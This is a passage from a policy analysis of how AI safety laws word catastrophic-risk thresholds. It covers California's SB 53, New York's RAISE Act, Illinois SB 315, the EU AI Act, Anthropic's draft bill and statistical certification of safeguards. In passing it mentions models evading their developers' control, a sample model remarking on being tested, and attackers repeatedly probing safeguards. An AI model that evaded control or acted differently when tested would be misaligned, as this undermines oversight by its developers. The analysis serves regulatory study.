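The outcome therefore depends on who bears the burden of proof. If the company had to prove that the model lacks the ability, it would have to add safeguards or run the laboratory trial. A regulator that had to prove the model has the ability probably couldn't block the release.

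Even after a company tests its model, the legal outcome may still depend on which side has the burden of proof. Suppose the law sets the threshold at a rise of 5 percentage points in novices' success rate, and the company runs a trial with 80 people in each group. Four succeed without the model and eight with it, a rise of 5 points with a margin of error of about 8 points. On this evidence alone, the true effect is about as likely to be above the threshold as below it, so the side with the burden of proof loses.

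With 430 people in each group, the margin would shrink to about 3.5 points. A company has a reason to pay for the larger trial if it has to prove its model safe, but if the regulator has to prove danger, the company does better with a small trial or none.

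## How AI laws and bills word the threshold

American laws on AI catastrophes mostly give a figure for the harm, such as 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but only an adjective for the probability. The risk has to be "material", "unreasonable", "significant" or "imminent". The EU's AI Act gives no figure for the harm or the probability. Under the laws now in force, the company that built the model usually has to decide what probability the adjective stands for.

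### California's SB 53, phrase by phrase

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a *catastrophic risk* as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's creation, storage, use or release of a frontier model "will materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

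"Foreseeable" excludes little, as in negligence law, because companies already test their models for help with biological weapons.

The word "material" matters more, and SB 53 doesn't define it. American securities law offers one possible meaning. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that whether merger talks are material to shareholders depends on both the probability of the merger and its importance to the company. If a court read SB 53 the same way, a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people might be material, while a 1 in a billion chance of the same attack might not. But a court could also read the word as setting a fixed minimum probability, so that a remote risk is immaterial however many people it threatens.

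"Materially contribute" is a causation test that is probably easier to meet than the usual one in negligence. Under SB 53, a company has to consider the risk from a model that could make a real contribution to attacks, even if no victim could prove that a particular attack would have failed without it. The Act excludes information that is available elsewhere in a substantially similar form. A company could therefore argue that a model that repeats textbook biology creates no catastrophic risk. That argument would be much weaker for a model that finds the mistake in a particular experiment.

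The figure of 50 people includes serious injuries, so an attack that seriously injured 51 people and killed nobody would count as catastrophic. The definition treats that attack the same as one that kills a million people, whereas an F-N curve would require the deadlier attack to be less likely. A court could add that requirement only by reading "material" as a balance of probability and harm.

The phrase "single incident" excludes harm that builds up from many smaller events. In the ransomware example, the model added 100 attacks a year costing $10 million each. SB 53 would not treat that risk as catastrophic, even though the added harm totals $1 billion a year.

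The definition also doesn't specify a time period. A yearly probability of 1 in 1,000 comes to about 1 in 100 over ten years, so a model might pose a material risk over its lifetime but not over its first year.

### What a company must do under SB 53

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that includes the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert the authorities within 24 hours. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

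The Act does not forbid a company from releasing a model that poses a catastrophic risk. The company chooses its own thresholds and decides whether the model has crossed them. It may loosen the thresholds if it publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it wrote that the requirements would formalise what it and many competitors already did.

*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) shows how little a company can do and still comply. Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, gives the example of xAI, which published a bare framework that describes its safety practices in general terms. California has no realistic way to demand more. Companies must follow their frameworks, and the state can penalise a company that breaks a specific promise, but this also gives companies a reason to make vague promises.

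### New York, Illinois and the vetoed SB 1047

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have set an acceptance limit. It would have prohibited a developer from releasing a covered model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. A critical harm meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, from causes such as a biological weapon or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The developer would have judged the risk first, and a court could have reviewed that judgement if the attorney general sued.

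To decide whether a risk was "unreasonable", a court would probably have weighed it against the model's benefits and the cost of further safeguards, as in negligence cases. A 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster might be "material" but still reasonable if the model was very useful and no affordable safeguard could reduce the danger.

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting mainly to its scope. The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in a risky setting, and he thought this could give the public a false sense of security.

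New York's legislature passed a similar ban in June 2025. The original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act prohibited any release that would create an unreasonable risk of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, drops the ban and follows California in requiring companies to publish and follow their own frameworks. New York's Department of Financial Services will have some power to make rules under the Act, though Bullock doubts that a state financial regulator could supervise California's software companies very closely.

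Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI safety law when Governor Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Its definition of catastrophic risk is nearly identical to those in California's and New York's laws (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury (Illinois Senate GOP, *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*, 2026).

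SB 315 adds a yearly audit by an independent firm. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits become mandatory a year later, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The auditor checks whether the company has complied, so a company with undemanding thresholds could pass. Because companies choose and pay their auditors, Bullock also expects auditors to compete for business by causing clients as little trouble as possible. The Act requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but gives no agency explicit power to write those standards for AI.

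### The EU's presumption and Measure 4.1

The EU's AI Act uses a compute threshold to identify the models it regulates most strictly. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' figure. The model in the earlier calculation, at 6 × 10²⁴ operations, would fall below the EU threshold. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The developer may argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold if it does pose such a risk.

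The EU AI Act defines *systemic risk* by a model's reach or its "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It sets no minimum death toll, financial loss or probability. Developers must assess and mitigate these risks, but the Act does not specify how much risk may remain.

The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lets developers decide what level of risk is acceptable. The code is voluntary, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Under Measure 4.1 of its safety and security chapter, each company defines *risk tiers*, mainly in terms of what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and they must include at least one that the current model has not reached. The company must explain and justify how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable.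 It must also add a safety margin to allow for weak tests, later improvements in the model's abilities, and safeguards that fail.

Measure 4.2 then allows the company to proceed only if it has found the risks acceptable. This is the closest rule to an acceptance limit now in force for frontier AI. Like the Seoul commitments, it lets the company both set the limit and estimate the risk. But the company has to defend its limit to the Commission's AI Office, while SB 53 does not require American companies to defend theirs. The safety margin would also require the company in the sample case to account for the model's remarks about being tested.

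The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. If its evaluation of a model raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, it can request stronger safeguards. It can also request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model where necessary and appropriate. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. "Serious and substantiated concern" is a test of evidence, much like the rule against conjecture in *Pfizer*, so the Commission could request safeguards without first proving how likely the harm is.

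### Power to stop a release

None of the three American state laws lets an official stop a release because the model is too dangerous. The federal government has no law written for that purpose either, but it has done it once. On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to prohibit Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. According to Bullock, this amounted in practice to an order to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock argues that, whether or not the danger justified the order, the government used powers not designed for AI and gave the company no due process.

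Anthropic had already called for a formal power of this kind. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that month that governments should block or reverse the release of models that do not meet high safety standards, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The policy framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June would let a government agency act if a company's risk assessment or an independent evaluator found that the company's models "pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm", even with safeguards in place.

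The framework recommends California's definition of catastrophic risk but does not give a probability for "significant". Courts would face the same problem as in the Benzene case, and might disagree with the agency about what counts as significant. Under one of the framework's optional safeguards, the agency could not act on its own assessment of the risk, so the evaluator would decide first.

The agency could also act without making any finding about risk. A company would be in violation if it had not completed the required reports and evaluations, if its evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, or if the evaluator had too little time or access to do the work properly. Possible remedies for each violation include fines and a ban on releasing further models until the company corrects the problem. In extreme cases the agency could restrict models already in use.

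Another option in the June framework would require the agency to sue for these remedies instead of imposing them itself. If a catastrophic risk were imminent, the court could hear the case faster, or the agency could impose a temporary measure that would lapse unless a court upheld it.

### The dispute over Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only if the risk was both foreseeable and imminent, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The draft used California's harm figures of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Officials would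 also have to show that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, as Novara Media reported in *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026).

Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to make this case to a federal judge in Washington. The judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or the independent evaluators, as Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. The judge would also have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

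Under the draft, no other federal agency could have suspended a model, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending one because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make dangerous models harder to stop than they are under existing law.

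The writer Zvi Mowshowitz called the test for blocking a model an "absurdly high bar". Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the company had taken the harm threshold from California law. He added that the draft would not remove companies' liability or the government's other powers to protect the public. He also accepted that it was probably time to reconsider the threshold.

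Cimino was right about where the figures came from, but they have a different effect in the draft. In SB 53, they determine which risks a company has to write about, so a high figure means companies have less to write. In a blocking power, the same figure prevents the government from stopping a model that would seriously injure 40 people. California's definition also omits the word "imminent". Cutting the figure from 50 people to 10 would have made little difference if the government still had to prove that the harm was about to happen.

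Cimino defended the strict test by arguing that the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse, though he agreed that the bar must not be so high that nobody can use the power when they need it. The Fable 5 order shows why an AI company would worry about abuse. Cimino compared the proposed procedure to emergency powers over workplaces and chemicals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to take a model down first and argue afterwards. He pointed out that even under the workplace safety law, a judge can issue a temporary order before hearing from the employer.

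Both concerns are legitimate, and Anthropic's June framework addressed them better than its October draft bill. The framework allowed a temporary block on modest evidence, which would lapse unless a court confirmed it. This limits the damage from a wrongful order or a delayed one. The draft bill applied the strictest test at the start, when the government would know least about the model.

Anthropic promised in October to rewrite the part of its draft that overrides state laws. In December Amodei conceded that this part had been too broad and that the company should not have presented the text as a nearly finished bill (凤凰网, *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准*, 2026). He said Anthropic would support measures to delay or block a release that posed a major safety risk, with federal rules serving mainly as a minimum that states could exceed. *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework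 Into Federal Legislative Text* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that he had not read the draft himself.

### Proposals in Congress and California

Critics of Anthropic's draft mostly compared it with a bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The two representatives released a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, in June 2026 and introduced a version of it in July as the FRONTIER Act. The discussion draft copied some of SB 53's transparency rules almost word for word. But it also let the Commerce Department set minimum standards for company frameworks and required a federal AI centre to license independent auditors. An agency with those powers could replace an adjective with something more exact without waiting for a new law.

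Under the discussion draft, auditors would have judged whether a company's safeguards were adequate. But Bullock found it unclear whether a company with inadequate safeguards would have to do anything about them, as long as it had hired an auditor and handed over its records. The draft would also have overridden state laws on AI development for three years.

Senate negotiators have discussed a *duty of care*, under which AI companies would have to take reasonable precautions against catastrophe. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) reported in September that the commerce secretary could ask companies for proof of those precautions and send government auditors to test their models. Rozen could not establish which precautions would count as "reasonable". This duty would resemble the one in negligence law, except that the government could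 enforce it before anyone was hurt.

The Senate proposal would also let the government block certain unsafe models, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). If the block took effect before the challenge, the company would bear the burden of delay. Under Anthropic's draft, the model would stay available until the government had won, so the public would bear the risk in the meantime. The senators had not published a text by mid-September and were still debating how much power the government should have. President Trump suggested he would not sign such a bill, because he considered existing powers adequate.

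Another bill, from July 2026, would give the Department of Homeland Security a shutdown power. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed banning superintelligence outright, with prison sentences of up to 20 years. A ban avoids the question of probability, but courts would have to decide which systems count as superintelligent. Congress has passed none of these proposals.

On 18 November 2026, California published a report that recommends giving officials the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline safety standards instead of the companies. It could also cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI. The legislature would have to turn these recommendations into law and define "emergency", which could mean anything from an attack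 in progress to a worrying test result.

The main wordings compare as follows.

| Law or proposal | Harm figure | Probability term | Who decides | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion | "Foreseeable and material" | The company | It must publish and follow its own framework |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended (from January 2027) | Virtually the same | Virtually the same | The company | Much the same, with some state rules |
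| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Virtually the same | Virtually the same | The company | Much the same, with outside audits from 2028 |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million | "Unreasonable" | The company, then a court | No release |
| EU AI Act and code (in force) | None | "Reasonably foreseeable" effects | The company, under Commission supervision | Companies that signed the code may proceed only if they find the risk acceptable |
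| Anthropic's framework (June 2026) | California's definition recommended | "Significant" | An evaluator or the company, then an agency or court | Fines, or limits on release and use |
| Anthropic's draft bill (October 2026, under revision) | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion | "Foreseeable" and "imminent" | A federal court | Release or use blocked |
| Senate duty of care (under negotiation) | None published | "Reasonable" precautions | The Commerce Department and courts | Proof of precautions, possible block |
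| California's report (November 2026) | None yet | "Emergency" | The state | Immediate shutdown |

### Why "imminent" excludes most low-probability risks

A risk can last for years without any harm ever being imminent. If attacks happen at random, at a steady average rate, the chance of one in the next 30 days is about a twelfth of the yearly chance. Suppose a court read "imminent" as requiring an attack to be more likely than not within 30 days. The model would then have to cause more than eight attacks a year on average:

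1 − e^(−8.4 × 30/365) ≈ 0.5.

A model that caused one mass-casualty attack every year would fall far short, with about an 8% chance in any 30 days.

The word "imminent" is particularly unsuitable for decisions made before a model is released. Nobody outside the company has the model yet, and a terrorist group would need months to learn from it and do the laboratory work. Officials could show that an attack was imminent if the police found a group preparing one with the model's help, but stopping that group would be more urgent than blocking the model. If the company had already published the weights, it would also be too late to block the model.

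The laws Cimino used for comparison define "imminent" more broadly. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act, a danger is imminent if officials could reasonably expect it to cause death or serious harm immediately or before the usual enforcement procedures could remove it. The Toxic Substances Control Act similarly treats a chemical risk as imminent if injury is likely before an ordinary regulation could take effect. Because a regulation can take years, harm that is years away can still count as imminent. A similar definition for AI would solve the problem of timing but not of low probability, because the harm would still have to be likely or reasonably expected.

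American waste law goes further by allowing lawsuits over waste that "may present an imminent and substantial endangerment" to health or the environment. In *Maine People's Alliance v. Mallinckrodt* (2006), two environmental groups sued over mercury that a chemical plant had released into the Penobscot River. The federal appeals court held that the threat must be close at hand but the harm could come later, and that a reasonable prospect of serious harm was enough. It upheld an order requiring the company to pay for a scientific study of the contamination. If an AI statute used similar wording, a judge could order a company to pay for a laboratory trial before release.

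### The sample case under three wordings

All three wordings below cover help with a biological weapon, and an attack that kills 1,000 people is well above California's harm figure of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The five experts considered only attacks on the scale of 1,000 deaths, so their estimates may be too low for the risk that the law describes. If an attack that meets California's figure were 20 times as likely as one that kills 1,000, Expert C's estimate of 0.1% a year would become about 2%.

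Under SB 53, the company could release the model whichever expert was right. It would have to publish its framework and a report on the model. A court might later have to decide whether the risk was "material", but the release would be legal even if the court found that it was. The state could fine the company for skipping a laboratory trial with novices, but only if its framework had promised one.

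The next table applies the other two wordings. It assumes that an evaluator using Anthropic's June framework would apply the 1 in 1,000 benchmark associated with the Benzene case to the yearly chance of an attack. That is one possible reading, since the benchmark was for one worker's risk over a working life.

| Expert | Added yearly probability | "Significant" at 1 in 1,000 a year? | Chance of an attack within 30 days |
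|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 1,000,000 | No | 1 in 12 million |
| B | 1 in 10,000 | No | 1 in 120,000 |
| C | 1 in 1,000 | Yes, just | 1 in 12,000 |
| D | 1 in 200 | Yes | 1 in 2,400 |
| E | 1 in 20 | Yes | 1 in 240 |

Under Anthropic's October draft, a judge would probably refuse to block the model even if they accepted Expert E's estimate, because a harm with a 1 in 240 chance of happening over the next month is hardly imminent. The company could also point to alternatives to blocking it, such as limiting detailed help with pathogens to vetted biologists.

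Weighing the harm of the order would probably favour the company too. If the model earned $1 billion a year, a month's delay would cost about $83 million in revenue. The attack would cause $13.7 billion in losses, so on Expert E's estimate the expected loss over a month is about $57 million. That comparison would be misleading if the company planned to publish the weights, because publication is irreversible and a month's delay would leave time to test the model first, which is worth more than avoiding one month of risk.

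Under the June framework, the outcome would depend on which expert the evaluator believed. An evaluator who accepted Expert C's estimate could find a significant risk, and the agency could then seek to restrict the model. If the evaluator accepted Expert B's estimate instead, the agency could not act on the size of the risk. But it could still act if the evaluator had needed a laboratory trial to reach a sound conclusion and the company had not allowed enough time or access for one. The agency would then only have to prove that the evaluation was inadequate, which is much easier than proving the probability of an attack.

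## Turning a risk limit into a rule that can be tested

A legislature could replace words like "material" in today's AI laws with a number, such as 1 in 10,000 a year, but nobody can measure the probability of a catastrophe directly. A workable rule has to connect that number to things officials can measure, such as test scores, how often safeguards fail and how well novices do in a laboratory.

### From a risk limit to a capability threshold

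Koessler and colleagues propose a two-step method. A regulator or company first sets a risk limit, such as the largest acceptable increase in the yearly probability of an attack. Analysts then build a *risk model*, which traces how an AI model's abilities could lead to harm, and use it to find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit without more safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold. Decisions about particular models depend mainly on the threshold, because companies can test abilities more reliably than they can estimate risks.

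A risk limit is useful even if it is only applied indirectly. It can be stated in the same units for hacking and biological risks, which helps companies avoid spending heavily on one danger while neglecting a larger one. A company that sets the limit in advance can't wait for the risk estimate and then declare it acceptable. The limit also leaves companies free to find the cheapest safeguard that works.

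Koessler and colleagues nevertheless advise against deciding a release on a risk estimate alone. Companies know what their models can do, while governments hold the intelligence about potential attackers, so neither has all the information. Critics also object that AI, like electricity, has too many uses for its developer to foresee every consequence. The reply is that a law can specify which harms count, starting with large single events for which no other company could be held responsible. Choosing the limit involves hard judgements about the value of lives, but companies already make them implicitly whenever they release a model.

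The estimate can still serve as a check. If it exceeds the limit, the company might have to notify its board or the regulator, or run more tests. This would help catch a capability threshold that was wrong or out of date. However, Koessler and colleagues would let a company keep a threshold that its own estimates suggest is too loose, if the capability is very useful or the company has good reasons to distrust the estimates. A regulator should at least require the company to publish those reasons.

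### Finding the point where the limit is crossed

The expected-harm calculation that Anterola and colleagues use for cyberattacks can supply the second step. As a formula, the added harm from each type of attack is:

s × (N₁ × p₁ × h₁ − N₀ × p₀ × h₀).

*N* is the number of attempts a year, *p* is each attempt's chance of success, *h* is the harm per success, and *s* is the adjustment for the form of release. Values marked 1 apply with the AI model, and those marked 0 apply without AI.

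Suppose criminals attempt 2,000 attacks a year on small businesses, 5% succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The harm without AI is $100 million a year. If the legislature allows a model to add $50 million, and the model changes only the success rate, the limit is reached when:

2,000 × (p₁ − 0.05) × $1 million = $50 million, so p₁ = 7.5%.

The capability threshold is therefore the test result that corresponds to a success rate of 7.5%. Experts have to judge which result that is, and their judgment is the least reliable step in the method.

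The threshold also depends on the other inputs. If the model encouraged more criminals to try and attempts rose to 3,000 a year, the added harm would reach $50 million even with no rise in the success rate. If the company instead served only vetted customers and this cut *s* to 0.1, the success rate could rise to 30% before the model reached the limit.

Real risk models have many more inputs, and these are often correlated. A group that is good at breaking into networks is probably also good at avoiding detection. Ten inputs form 45 pairs, any of which could be correlated, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* reports that most current models treat all inputs as independent, which is rarely justified. One alternative is a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of linked probabilities in which a change to one input carries through to the others. However, experts then have to estimate the strength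 of the links as well.

### How good the safeguards must be

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) adds safeguards to the calculation. Its scheme, from SaferAI, combines a *risk tolerance* (the limit), a *key risk indicator* (such as a test score) and a *key control indicator* (a measure of how well the safeguards work). Any two of these determine the third.

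In the small-business example, the tolerance is $50 million a year. The next table gives the share of the added harm that safeguards would have to prevent at different levels of ability.

| Attackers' success rate with the model | Added harm without safeguards | Minimum share that safeguards must prevent |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5% | $50 million | 0% |
| 10% | $100 million | 50% |
| 15% | $200 million | 75% |
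| 30% | $500 million | 90% |

If the company cannot reach the required performance, Campos and colleagues would make it pause development until it can. They recommend doing most of the work before the final training run, when there is less commercial pressure to meet a release date.

They give a fictional example in which a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, needs a specified level of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%. They concede that such links are hard to establish with current methods. In 2026, Anterola and colleagues rejected Cybench as an indicator because leading models already scored about 93%.

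A developer can also treat the tolerance as a total and divide it between different dangers. American regulators once limited the risk from each of three rocket launch dangers (debris, toxic gas and blast) to 30 in a million. According to Koessler and colleagues, the regulators replaced these limits with a combined limit of 1 in 10,000, which is about the same total. A combined limit is better for AI because a company can't increase the risk it is allowed by splitting one danger into several categories.

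### A provisional figure for cyberattacks, but not for biology

Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum cyber threshold shared by all companies, based on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. A model crosses the threshold if its rate of completing the whole attack is distinguishable from zero when each attempt is limited to 100 million tokens. In the results they collected, no model released before 2026 completed the attack, but GPT-5.5 then did so in 2 of 10 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. A shared threshold would have covered both models. Without one, OpenAI applied extra safeguards under its own cyber threshold, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold to apply.

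The result of the statistical test rises above zero after a single success, so one completed attack is enough to cross the threshold. The number of attempts therefore has to be fixed in advance. A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts has only a 40% chance of crossing the threshold in 10 attempts, but a 95% chance in 60.

Their dollar estimate is much less certain. They start from worldwide cybercrime harm of $500 billion a year, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion, nearly three quarters of it from common crimes such as phishing. To bring that down to $1 billion, a company would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access creates.

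Many of the inputs are the authors' assumptions, including how much AI helps each kind of attacker and how much each form of release reduces exposure. They also chose the baseline for each type of attack so that the total came to $500 billion, and they left out AI's benefits to defenders. They argue that public access would exceed the $1 billion limit anywhere in the baseline's range, which is plausible because a 0.2% rise in cybercrime from the central figure of $500 billion would be enough. But almost any tool useful to criminals would also exceed that limit. The $1 billion figure comes from California's law, where it refers to a single incident, and it is too low as a limit on a yearly worldwide total. The threshold based on the simulated attack does not depend on any of these figures.

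For biological attacks, Anterola and colleagues conclude that no one can yet give a defensible figure. They divide an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection. An attacker has to complete every stage, so even perfect advice on planning can't raise the overall chance of success above the chance of completing the physical work. Existing tests mostly measure knowledge, and no validated test covers every stage. Sophisticated attacks are also so rare that almost no data exist to check an estimate against.

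They therefore describe only a possible future threshold, which could apply when a model at least doubles the chance of success in a cautious reading of expert estimates, with most of the gain in the physical stages. The necessary estimates do not exist. Until they do, a regulator needs a rule for biological risk that relies more on trials and less on predicted deaths.

### Statistical certification

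*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) separates choosing an acceptable failure rate from checking whether a system meets it. A public authority first sets the rate and the range of conditions in which it applies. A developer then tests the system on random samples from that range and calculates an upper bound on its failure rate. The system passes if this bound is no higher than the authority's limit. It needs a new certificate after any material update or change of use.

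Their example is a car's automatic braking system, with a limit of one failure in a billion hours. They outline how certification would work but do not test a real car.

The separation is valuable because engineers can't quietly choose the acceptable risk while designing the test. Outsiders can also repeat the test without seeing inside the model. But the technical half is harder, as a simple calculation shows. If a system fails with probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives:

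(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

Under the *rule of three*, *n* trials without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Reaching that confidence takes about 300 failure-free trials for a rate below 1 in 100, 30,000 for a rate below 1 in 10,000, and 3 billion for a rate below one in a billion.

Levy and Perl try to get around this by measuring how close the system comes to failing. Their tool records how confident the system was in its best wrong answer, checks whether these values follow a bell curve, and uses the curve to calculate how often the system would fail. This lets it estimate failure rates too low to appear in the sample, but only by assuming that the curve keeps its shape where there are no data. In the validation they cite, on small networks, the tool's estimates were within 1% of the true values, but even an error a hundredth of that size would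 be far too large to confirm a rate of one in a billion.

The method has further problems with AI misuse. When researchers added random typing errors to language models' input text, the results often did not follow a bell curve. The tool also measures accidental failures, not deliberate attacks. An attacker chooses the inputs most likely to work and can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past a safeguard, 1,000 attempts have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A test of safeguards should therefore count a persistent tester's whole campaign as one trial, rather than each question.

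### Who should choose the limit

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts about this in autumn 2024. The researchers who ran the survey came from Oxford, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The experts answered on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement).

| Who should set thresholds | Average answer |
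|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies for now, and governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies | −0.03 |
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |

The experts agreed even more strongly that conflicts of interest can influence the process (1.54) and that outsiders should be able to verify the thresholds (1.56). They preferred that accredited third parties do this.

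The support for panels deserves some caution because about 70% of the people invited came from the OECD's own network of AI experts, the kind of people such panels would include. Respondents also rated input from the general public lower (0.66) than input from academics (1.43), although the public would bear most of the risk.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) drew on a roundtable in Berkeley and an online workshop with people from universities, companies, civil society and government. Such broad consultation can expose mistakes and missing viewpoints, but the participants did not necessarily endorse the recommendations, and nobody elected them to decide how much risk the public should accept.

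Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the tolerance through a democratically legitimate process and that, until they do, companies should publish their own and consult the public. A sensible division of labour would have a panel advise, the legislature vote on the limit, and a regulator convert it into tests. The legislature would then be accountable for the value judgement without having to rewrite the law whenever a benchmark went out of date.

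### Gaming, safety margins, proof and revision

A company can greatly lower a risk estimate through small changes. If it lowers each of five probabilities by a fifth, their product falls by about two thirds. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors and having different people estimate different stages of an attack, so that nobody can aim for a particular overall figure. One objection is that separate estimates hide the links between stages, since a group skilled enough to complete one stage is more likely to complete the next. The regulator can reduce this problem by giving every assessor the same description of the attackers and asking them to assume that the earlier stages succeeded.

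The EU's code of practice already requires a safety margin for what the tests leave out. But margins can multiply unnoticed. If three teams each add a tenfold margin, the final rule is a thousand times stricter than the legislature intended. Fingleton found a similar build-up of caution in nuclear regulation. It is better to report the uncertainty in each measurement separately, then apply one published margin at the end.

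The company should bear the burden of proof, as it does under Britain's ALARP duty, and show that its safeguards work. The rule can require it to show that a measured failure rate is below a stated figure, while the regulator supplies the number of likely attackers from government intelligence. Companies would not have to prove that a catastrophe will never happen, which they may object is impossible. Smaller companies might struggle to pay for a large trial, but several could share one if their models were similar enough.

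Thresholds also need regular revision. Experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues supported checking models at regular intervals (1.41) and whenever a company releases a new version (1.30). Changing rules could make planning difficult for companies, and each review gives lobbyists another chance to weaken the rules. The regulator could therefore update the tests every year but leave the risk limit to the legislature. The regulator should also fix the date of the baseline. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* warns that as attackers adopt AI, data on attacks without it will become harder to find.

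### A layered rule for the sample case

The following rule combines these ideas. Its numbers are illustrative.

1. The legislature sets a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year on the added probability of an attack that kills at least 1,000 people.
2. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ operations must notify the regulator and run a written biology test.
3. If the model matches specialists on that test, the company may not release it generally until it has shown that its safeguards are good enough.
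4. The regulator calculates how good they must be, with a tenfold safety margin.
5. An independent panel then estimates the remaining risk. If its median estimate is above the limit, the regulator can approve the release only with published reasons.
6. Approval lasts a year and covers only the version and form of release that the company tested.

As a precedent for the limit, Koessler and colleagues cite a British limit for transporting dangerous substances, under which an accident killing 1,000 people is unacceptable at the same probability.

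Suppose the model in the sample case exceeds the compute threshold and matches specialists on the written test. The regulator could use Expert C's breakdown of an attack, in which two groups a year try to use the model and one in ten successful attacks kills 1,000 people. The company has to supply evidence for the other two figures: the share of groups that get past the safeguards, *s*, and the share of those that succeed in the laboratory because of the model, *u*. With the safety margin, the target is 1 in 100,000:

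2 × s × u × 0.1 ≤ 0.00001, so s × u ≤ 0.00005.

Without a laboratory trial, the company must assume that half the groups would succeed. The rule of three then gives the amount of evidence it needs. In the table, a test campaign is a sustained attempt by skilled testers to get past the safeguards, and the novices work on a harmless substitute for the pathogen.

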